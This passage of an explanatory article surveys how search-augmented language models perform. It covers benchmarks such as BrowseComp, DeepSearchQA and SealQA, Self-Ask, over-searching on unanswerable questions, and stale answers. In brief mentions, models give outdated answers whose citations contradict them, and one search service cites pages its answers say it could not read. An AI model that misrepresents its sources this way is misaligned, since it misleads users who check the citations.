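| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 69.8% or 74.5% | 22.2% | 4.02 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 3.97 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% | 20.9% | 4.74 |
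| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4% | 66.3% | 22.6% | 4.49 |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 66.2% | 7.2% | 4.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2% | 65.0% | 26.9% | 4.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 3.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 13.0% | 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 21.5% | 3.38 |

(The paper gives two search scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't explain the difference.)

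Closed-book scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, and scores with search range from 60.0% to 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the gain from search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on both tests, but search may still have helped it, because the search questions are mostly harder.

Google DeepMind reports one comparison with and without search on the same questions. On the 932 questions in which a description replaced a name, Gemini models available when the team built the test scored 30% without search and 38% with it. The last filter removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so nearly all of that model's 60.0% score probably comes from search. The filter also makes the test harder for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for models that know different facts, which may partly explain why it came last.

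The rankings on the two tests differ considerably, and a model that gives few answers from memory can still be good at finding them with search. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the closed-book questions correctly, partly because it declined to answer 67.6% of them. With search it scored 67.9%, four points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done far better on the closed-book test.

Some of the differences between the models' scores with search come from how often they declined to answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 gave an answer, it was right 88.2% of the time, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro (87.6%). But it declined to answer 16.9% of the questions, compared with 4.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, which accounts for most of the 10.6-point gap in their scores.

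Models that searched more were not reliably more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with 3.39 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast searched the most and came eighth. Across the 15 models, the correlation between searches and accuracy is about 0.2, or about 0.5 without Gemini 3 Pro. Every model averaged more than three searches, so Kale's limit of two would have stopped many of these attempts early.

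The top score has since risen slightly. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on FACTS Search in late March 2026, with 85.6%, and first on the closed-book test, with 78.9%. Another issue of The Aggregate Digest named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the closed-book leader with 63.2%, but that must be wrong, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 76.4% in December 2025.

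## How many searches to run

Models that searched more on Google DeepMind's test weren't reliably more accurate, but some questions need more than one query. One example is "Who was president of the U.S. when superconductivity was discovered?" Pages about superconductivity give the year, 1911, but seldom name the president, and pages about presidents list their years in office without mentioning superconductivity. A search for the whole question works only if some page happens to cover both. Otherwise, the model has to find the year before it can search for "Who was president of the U.S. in 1911?"

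The example comes from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Self-Ask. FreshPrompt later beat Self-Ask on FreshQA.

### Self-Ask, step by step

A Self-Ask prompt opens with a few demonstrations in which someone splits a question into simpler ones and answers each in turn. The model copies the pattern, and a program runs the searches:

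1. The model writes that it needs follow-up questions, then writes the first one: "When was superconductivity discovered?"
2. It writes "Intermediate answer:", as in the demonstrations. The program stops it there, sends the follow-up question to Google and adds the answer, 1911, to the text.
3. The model continues from the longer text and writes "Who was president of the U.S. in 1911?" The program searches again and adds William Howard Taft.
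4. The model sees that it has what it needs and gives Taft as the final answer.

Self-Ask also works without a search engine, with the model writing the intermediate answers itself. This let Press and colleagues measure the effects of splitting questions and searching separately. They used GPT-3 with few-shot prompts throughout. *ReSearch* (2025) describes one of their three test sets, Bamboogle, as 125 two-step questions that a popular search engine can't answer directly. The other two are larger sets of multi-step questions built from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

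| Few-shot prompt | Bamboogle | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 17.6% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| Chain of thought | 46.4% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Self-Ask without search | 57.6% | 30.0% | 13.8% |
| Self-Ask with Google | 60.0% | 40.1% | 15.2% |

Self-Ask with search scored 42.4 points higher than ordinary few-shot prompting on Bamboogle, 14.7 higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 9.6 higher on MuSiQue. Search contributed only 2.4 of the 42.4 points on Bamboogle, or three questions. The rest came from making GPT-3 work in steps, since it could already supply many of the facts without search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, search added 10.1 points, while splitting the question added almost nothing over chain of thought.

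GPT-3 models often failed to combine facts they could state separately. Press and colleagues found that when a model correctly answered both steps of a two-step question separately, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. That share didn't shrink as the models grew.

Each search in Self-Ask depends on the answer to the previous one, so an early mistake misdirects the later searches. If the first search had returned 1957, the year the main theory of superconductivity was published, the second would have returned Eisenhower.

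### Questions that take dozens of searches

Some questions don't split into a chain of steps. OpenAI's BrowseComp (Wei et al., 2025) has 1,266 such questions. Their writers started from a fact and described it through several clues, each of which fits many possible answers. One question asks for a paper published at the EMNLP conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed paper takes a few minutes, but finding it could mean looking up author backgrounds for thousands of papers.

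The writers checked that OpenAI's models at the time couldn't answer their questions and that the answers weren't on the first page of results for any of five simple Google searches. *FineVerify* (2026) reports that the questions in a later version of the test break down into about 13 sub-questions each.

OpenAI's first results show a large difference between having a search tool and searching persistently:

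| System, 2025 | Accuracy on BrowseComp |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% |
| o1, closed-book | 9.9% |
| Deep research | 51.5% |

Browsing added only 1.3 points for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o with browsing, even without searching, presumably by inferring likely answers from the clues and its training. Deep research, an agent that may search for many minutes and changes its plan as it reads, answered just over half the questions correctly. Part of that gain comes from its stronger model, which OpenAI had trained on similar tasks. People who had up to two hours per question gave up on about 70% of them.

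The best systems now answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, from September 2026, lists 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. LLM Reference, a site that collects developers' own scores, lists 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a limit of 500 steps per question. These scores are too close to rank the models. They also come without closed-book scores, so it's unclear how many answers the newer models already knew or could infer.

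Teams of agents do somewhat better than single agents. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, and that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team.

This much searching uses a lot of tokens. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) ran a team of GPT-5 agents on all 1,266 questions and averaged 491 steps per question. The coordinating agent alone used 21.75 million tokens per question, mostly because it reread its own history at every step. The single-search pipeline in *BM25 Wins at Scale* used 5,800 tokens, about 3,700 times fewer. *ArcticSwarm* also needed backup search engines because Brave, which the system tried first, failed on 35.1% of the distinct queries. Two other services recovered nearly all of these.

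### Whether longer searches find more

The high scores of persistent systems don't show that any given system would improve by searching longer. To test this, researchers need to know which documents contain the answer, and on the live web they usually don't. BrowseComp-Plus therefore replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. According to *CAFE* (2026), the collection includes supporting documents that people have verified and misleading ones that resemble them.

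Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open models on its 830 questions with the same search engine and tools. The last column gives the average share of the key documents (those sufficient to derive the answer) that each model's searches returned.

| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Key documents found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
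| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |

The most accurate agent ran the fewest searches, and the least accurate ran the most. Accuracy rose with the share of key documents an agent found. With only six agents, this could just mean that better models are better at everything, so Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a key document, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. So the agents could hardly ever answer from memory, and their accuracy depended mostly on finding the evidence.

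Most agents either found the evidence early or never found it. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, turned up no new relevant document. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one, probably because the agents kept searching when they hadn't found the answer, as models did in Kale's tests.

Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep at most 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. They counted the correct runs that had found a key document by the 20th search (or never found one) and assumed that the agent would have given the same answer if stopped there, so a real limit could lose more correct answers. A limit of 20 would probably also be too low for the live web. On 200 BrowseComp questions with open-web search, GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate agent tested (64.0%) and used the fewest tool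 calls, but it still made about 65 per question.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test with questions about Korea, tested a higher search limit directly, on a smaller scale. It normally allows ten calls to the search tool. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 calls when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, so the limit might have been cutting off some useful searches. But in a test of two other models, raising the limit to 20 lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy by 1 point and raised K-EXAONE's by 4. Switching from Perplexity's search service to Exa's lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy by 12 points and raised K-EXAONE's by 3. The paper calls the choice of service a weak predictor of success, but the 12-point loss is larger than either change from raising the limit.

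The better agents wrote better queries. The weakest agent in Liu and Zhu's test, gpt-oss-120b, repeated nearly the same query on 5.0% of its moves, while GLM 5.1 never did. GLM 5.1 also sent almost two queries at a time, trying different angles before it read any results. A developer could have the program reject near-duplicate queries and tell the agent to try another approach, though Liu and Zhu didn't test that.

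### Knowing when a list is complete

An agent looking for one paper can stop when it finds one that fits every clue. It's harder to know when to stop if the question asks for every item of some kind. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 questions, many of which have a list as the answer. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data from 2023. The questions refer to fixed dates or sources so that the answers stay the same.

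The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the agent listed). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose four countries qualify and an agent lists five, three of them correct. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is about 67%. The paper also reports how often the list was exactly right.

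| System | Exactly right | Nothing right | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 45.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

Google's agent stopped too early about as often as it went too far. On 10.3% of questions it gave the complete list plus at least one wrong item, and on about 14% it found only some of the correct items. Other errors were unrelated to the number of searches. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet with the airport data it needed, reported that it couldn't open Excel files and gave up. Google's agent also failed to read the data but kept looking and got part of the answer.

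Gupta and colleagues give neither closed-book scores nor the number of searches, so the table can't show how much each search added. They did find that the share of exactly right answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. If these figures count a question as correct whenever any of the attempts was right, a user would still need a way to pick the right one.

Scores on DeepSearchQA have also risen quickly. thezvi's post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists 94.2% for Anthropic's newer model. The post doesn't specify which of the two measures this is, but the score would beat January's best result by at least 12 points on either.

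### Searching for answers that don't exist

All the tests above reward an agent for continuing to search, because every question in them has an answer, but real users also ask questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines how search affects responses to these questions. It defines over-searching as searching when it can't improve the response, either because the model already knows enough or because there is nothing to find.

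Their test has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Those 594 are of three kinds:

- 146 ask about something unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
- 192 have a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- 256 leave out something the model needs. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state.

The other half are answerable questions with similar wording and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. A model should answer these and abstain on the rest, where abstaining includes asking for clarification or correcting the premise.

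Nine models answered the questions both closed-book and with a search tool they could call up to ten times. The tool returned passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. Six of the models also ran with live web search. Xie and colleagues don't give a separate closed-book average for those six, but readers can calculate it from the individual scores.

| Models and source | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
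| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models, closed-book | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Nine models, Wikipedia | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| Six models, closed-book | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Six models, Wikipedia | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Six models, live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

Searching Wikipedia raised the nine models' answer accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0 points. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

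Hermes3-3B, one of the two smallest models, accounts for most of the average drop in abstention, falling from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi K2, gained slightly. The individual closed-book scores average 53.6%, not the 54.7% given in the paper, so the overall loss is about six points.

The six models lost 6.0 points of correct abstention with live web search, compared with 2.2 with Wikipedia, and gained about one more point in answer accuracy. The web has pages that seem to answer almost anything. Asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi K2 first replied that nobody had shown the city to exist. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts believe to be Atlantis.

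Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer or had something wrong with it. The models correctly abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents did so, and less than 20% of the time when none did. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since documents are more likely to mention a well-known problem.

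The grading may exaggerate the harm a little. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was told not to count a response with caveats as an abstention if the model keeps searching or trying to answer. This rule could apply only to models with search. The grader also disagreed with a person on 16 of 100 responses.

Even with these losses, most applications would benefit from searching. At the live-web rates, search would reduce the number of correct responses only if more than two thirds of the questions were unanswerable. This comparison assumes that a confident wrong answer is no worse than a missed one, which may not hold in medicine or law.

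### Tokens per correctness

To compare the cost of searching with its benefit, Xie and colleagues define a measure called tokens per correctness:

tokens per correctness = total of (generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) ÷ number of correct responses

The total covers all questions, including those the model got wrong. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Input tokens have a weight of 0.25 because providers charge less for them than for output tokens.

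Suppose a model answers ten questions without searching, using 100 input tokens and 200 generated tokens for each. If an input token costs a quarter as much as a generated token, each question costs the equivalent of 200 + 25 = 225 generated tokens, or 2,250 in total. If five answers are correct, that is 450 per correct answer. Now suppose the model searches once per question, which adds 1,600 input tokens and a search fee equivalent to 500 generated tokens. Each question then costs 200 + 425 + 500 = 1,125, or 11,250 in total. If seven answers are correct, that is about 1,607 per correct answer.

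Searching added 9,000 to the total for the two additional correct responses, or 4,500 each, almost three times this average.

The weight of 500 per search is also too low for cheap models. Xie and colleagues derive it from a typical search fee and the price of GPT-4o-mini, but at the prices they cite, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens.

They used the measure to test o4-mini with OpenAI's built-in search, raising the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy in this table is the average of answer accuracy and correct abstention.

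| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | Tokens per correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8% | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Answer accuracy rose most with the first search and peaked at a limit of about 7 searches, while correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19. Overall accuracy was therefore highest at a limit of 3. The exact position of either peak means little, because overall accuracy changed by less than one point between limits of 3 and 19. Over the same range, the cost per question nearly doubled.

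By the same figures, going from no search to one used the equivalent of about 69,000 generated tokens for each extra correct response, and raising the limit from one to three used about 73,000. These numbers are so high partly because half the questions have no answer, and searching mostly made the responses to those questions worse. The numbers would be much lower for ordinary factual questions.

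The choice of search tool affected token use more than the search limit did. With Xie and colleagues' own Wikipedia tool and a limit of ten searches, o4-mini used 1,020 tokens per correctness, compared with 7,490 with built-in search and a limit of nine. The Wikipedia tool returned three 100-word passages per search, and the built-in tool probably returned far more text. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also nearly tripled tokens per correctness, from 517 to 1,492, while answer accuracy rose by half a point and correct abstention fell by 1.2 points.

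Xie and colleagues also measured how many searches the models could have skipped. For each correct response, they cut the model's searches short and asked for an answer again, to find the fewest searches that still led to a correct answer. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per correct response when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% more than necessary, but only about one unnecessary search for every four correct responses.

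### Inviting the model to abstain

Changing the prompt increased abstentions by more than search had reduced them. Xie and colleagues tested three versions of the prompt on the six models, using Wikipedia. The first adds a sentence telling the model that the question may be unanswerable. The second also includes five demonstrations, three of which end in "I don't know". In the third, the model first classifies the question as answerable or not.

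| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| With a warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| With a warning and demonstrations | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Classify first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

Correct abstention rose by 10 to 13 points, and answer accuracy fell by less than two points. The cost also fell, probably in part because the models searched less for answers that don't exist. In 2023, by contrast, telling GPT-3.5 to check the premise cut its accuracy on ordinary FreshQA questions by more than half. Some newer models still lose accuracy. The warning alone lowered Llama-3.3-70B's answer accuracy by 5.5 points, but it raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's correct abstention by 16.3 points without lowering its answer accuracy.

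The demonstrations, including one about who will be US president in 2050, may have had an unfair advantage because they closely resemble the test questions. For a developer's own questions, the plain warning's results are a safer guide to what a prompt can do, and the warning adds only a few tokens.

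## When the evidence is found and the answer is still wrong

A model can give an outdated answer even when its search returns the current one. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna searched once, got 18 results and opened none. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

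Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested how often models find the evidence and still answer wrongly. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models. Of these, 62 are about drug labels, 52 about company finances, 47 about athletes' clubs and 43 about deaths. The other 21 are about company officers and the classification of chemicals.

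Luna first answered with OpenAI's built-in search. Then Luna and six configurations of open models answered using the same stored results, ten from Brave for each fact. The models could open the listed pages, but every search for a given fact returned the same ten results, whatever the query. The team inserted the page with the correct answer if it was missing, as it was for 62 of the 223 facts in this part. Any remaining errors therefore come mostly from how the models used the results.

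### What search added

Luna's closed-book answers to open questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, were correct 23.3% of the time, presumably through inference or luck. Built-in search raised this to 93.5%. When models judged whether a given claim was accurate, their closed-book accuracy was between 46% and 58%, about what guessing would give, and search raised every model's accuracy by 27 to 42 points.

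These percentages leave out abstentions. The table shows accuracy on open questions with search, first as a share of the answers models gave and then as a share of all the facts. The second figure is slightly too low because Walters and colleagues dropped a few faulty prompts. The last two columns cover all the prompt types they used.

| Model | Correct, answers given | Correct, all facts | Opened no page | Citation contradicted the answer |
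| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, built-in search | 93.5% | 84% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, stored results | 91.8% | 80% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 90% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 74% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 72% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 89.6% | 73% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 60% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

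The ranking depends on the measure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, but GLM-5.3-Flash answered 36 more questions correctly.

Error rates may be higher in ordinary use because most test prompts required a fixed final line in which the model could write "cannot verify". In a closed-book check, this requirement lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 points.

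### Answering from snippets

With built-in search, Luna searched for every prompt but opened no page for 53.6% of them, compared with 9.9% with the stored results. It still judged more claims correctly with built-in search (97.5%) than with the stored results (89.6%). Snippets are often enough to judge a claim, and OpenAI's built-in tool returned about 23 results per search, compared with ten in the stored results.

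Across all seven configurations with stored results, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were stale, compared with 1.3% of answers where the model cited a page it had opened. This doesn't prove that opening pages reduces stale answers, because Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, also relied most on snippets.

Much of the difference in stale answers comes from sports. When the open models answered sports prompts from snippets alone, 53 of 262 answers (20.2%) were stale, compared with one of 48 when they cited an opened page. Without these sports answers, the overall stale rates would be about 3.1% for snippets alone and 1.2% for opened pages.

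Sports was so difficult because the snippets often gave an athlete's old club. At least one snippet gave the new club for 72% of the sports facts, but at least one gave the old club for 70%. Finance snippets gave the current figure for 90% of facts and the old one for 44%. For drug labels, the snippets had the new wording for only 8% of facts and never had the old wording, so a model usually had to open a page. An athlete's current club is usually in the first line of their Wikipedia page, so one page visit would have settled most of the sports questions.

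Some questions were harder for every model. The models using stored results gave stale answers 12.9% of the time on prompts where Luna had also given a stale answer with built-in search, compared with 5.0% on other prompts.

### Citations that contradict the answer

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. When they asked for sources on open questions, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 for current answers. So a user who checked the link for a stale answer would usually discover that the answer was stale. In the PayPal example, checking the link wouldn't have helped, because the cited article was out of date too.

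A citation also doesn't show that the model read the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four AI search services and found that xAI's cited the test page in nearly every answer, but 46% of answers included a statement that the model couldn't read it. A service can also get old text when it opens a page. Anthropic's gave outdated answers for 20 test pages, compared with three misses on control pages, which suggests it was reading stored copies.

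### Putting the page in the prompt

To test whether models would use a page they didn't have to open, Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that each named an athlete's former club. The correct response was to reject every claim. The table shows how often three models accepted them. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
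| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Stored search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma didn't open a page in any of its 14 failures, and putting the right page in the prompt fixed all of them. But this also removed the other search results, some of which named the old club. The test therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the right page rather than from not seeing the wrong results.

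Search made Qwen3-8B accept many more outdated claims. Similarly, irrelevant paragraphs made GPT-3 get some PopQA questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Qwen3-8B may not have known the new clubs when it rejected claims without search, though, because rejecting every claim would have given it a perfect score.

Repeating the question after the evidence, as FreshPrompt does, may also help. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed prompts that asked the model to find the outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the full prompt after each opened page. The models got 41 right. They might have got some of these right on a second attempt anyway, and the team didn't check whether repeating the prompt made any correct answers wrong.

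### How the old answer can win inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that determine the next token. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's numbers into scores for possible tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows roughly which answer scores highest after each layer.

Walters and colleagues used this technique and a related one on three open models. They gave the models some facts about a player, including his old club as if it were current, and asked which club he plays for. In a second version of the prompt, they also included his current Wikipedia page. Anthony Gordon's club was Newcastle United in the list of facts and Barcelona on the Wikipedia page.

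When given the page, Qwen3-8B named the new club for 40 players and the old club for 13. When it answered correctly, the new club typically moved ahead in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When it answered wrongly, the new club was also ahead at first, but the old club passed it in the last few layers, so the page had influenced the model but not enough to change its answer. gpt-oss-20b showed the same late reversal. In Gemma's nine failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

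The main problem seems to be that the models fail to suppress the old answer. When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, adding the page raised the new club's score by 9.5 on average and lowered the old club's by 7.4. When it answered incorrectly, the new club's score rose by 3.4 and the old club's fell by only 2.4. When Gemma answered incorrectly, the old club's score hardly fell.

This is only partly a conflict between memory and evidence, because the old club was also written in the prompt. The readings also don't establish a cause. To establish one, researchers would have to change the numbers in particular layers and see whether the answer changed.

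### Why another 2026 test found under 72%

GPT-5 scored 71.4% on Kale's questions about changed facts, the best result with built-in search. That is 22 points below Luna's 93.5%, but most of the gap comes from how the two tests were set up and scored.

Kale's score counts abstentions as wrong. Counted that way, Luna's accuracy is about 84%. Luna searched on every question, while GPT-5 skipped the search on 8% of them. When GPT-5 did search, it scored about 78%, still about six points below Luna.

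One likely reason Luna always searched is that every prompt began with the date. Kale's questions used words such as "currently" without giving a date. Kale also limited models to two searches, but Luna averaged only 1.58 per prompt at OpenAI's default settings, so the limit probably explains little. Luna is a newer model, and Kale's exact-match grading may have rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording.

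The models using stored results had further advantages, since they could search up to five times and open up to five pages, and the correct page was always on the list. That guarantee can't explain Luna's 93.5%, which came from live search.

### Questions that search engines answer badly

Both tests use simple facts that a good page states directly. SealQA, by Pham and colleagues, uses questions for which search results conflict or don't contain the answer. One asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results are about their 2018 Turing Award, but they also shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Another asks how many offices Google has opened in three regions since the start of 2022, which the model has to work out by comparing old and current versions of a Wikipedia list (34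 − 23 = 11).

The test's larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. Seal-0 is a subset of 111 questions that five models, including GPT-4.1, got wrong on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Those models score zero on Seal-0 because Pham and colleagues chose questions they had failed. In this table, the last two models used FreshPrompt and the others used ChatGPT's built-in search.

| Model | Seal-Hard, closed-book | Seal-Hard, with search | Seal-0, with search |
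| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.3% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

FreshPrompt halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard. Its accuracy rose 1.6 points on fast-changing facts but fell 17.7 points on facts that never change. GPT-4.1 also did slightly worse with FreshPrompt (14.6%) than without search. FreshPrompt's large gains on FreshQA therefore depended on Google returning useful results for most questions.

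Models did a little worse when the search results were unhelpful than when they conflicted, probably because conflicting results at least include the right answer. For example, o3 scored 30.0% with unhelpful results and 34.7% with conflicting ones. But finding the right page is only part of the difficulty, because even when Pham and colleagues gave the models only a page with the answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%.

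People found the questions hard too. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50. The best scored 64.0%, while o3 scored 28.0%.

### More reasoning and more searching

In 2025 tests on SealQA, more reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on Seal-0, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may amplify misleading search results. But o4-mini only dropped from seven correct answers to five, which is too small a change to show that more reasoning did harm.

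Reasoning has since helped some newer models considerably. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 64 Seal-Hard questions whose answers change quickly. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with search from 26.6% to 54.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 35.9% to 56.2%, the best score. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell slightly, from 35.9% to 32.8%. GPT-5.4's accuracy without search also rose, from 10.9% to 29.7%, so much of its gain may have come from better inference rather than better use of search.

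The search tool mattered as much as the reasoning. On a wider set of 144 questions, which includes these 64, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search. With two outside services, it scored lower than without search: 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Kale found the reverse with a Google pipeline, but Kale's questions were much easier to look up.

In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 also scored low with outside search services, answering 25 or 26 of 100 Seal-Hard questions correctly with each of Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. At least one of the three runs was right on 44 questions, so the services had different strengths. The agent saw evidence for the correct answer on only 33 questions with Brave, 24 with Tavily and 19 with Firecrawl, so most of its wrong answers came from failing to find the evidence.

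An outside search service can work much better if the agent keeps searching. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on all 254 Seal-Hard questions with high reasoning effort and up to 100 turns, compared with the ten Selvam and Ghosh allowed. Using Serper's search results, Luna scored between 64.6% and 72.0% across four ways of storing and reading pages. Kim and colleagues blocked pages containing SealQA's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Pham and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-5 had found such pages.

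Seal-0 is still difficult for open models. LLM Stats' *Seal-0* page lists a score of 57.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Seer* (2026) raised the accuracy of a 397-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 40.5% by using separate models to choose each next step from 32 candidates.

### What misleads the newer models

For each wrong answer they reviewed, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with only the correct pages and, if it answered correctly, reran it with the other search results added back. GPT-5.4 made at least one error after retrieval in 88.9% of its reviewed wrong answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all of its reviewed wrong answers. Searches had missed evidence in only 27.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 23.1% of Gemini's.

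Kale attributed at most 17% of errors to misused evidence, but counted only the earliest fault in each answer, while Hu and colleagues could record several. Hu and colleagues' questions also needed more reasoning, and their samples were small (the reported percentages are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini).

Hu and colleagues tested which pages mislead models by giving GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of pages that always included the correct ones. The sets with misleading pages were similar in length.

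| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
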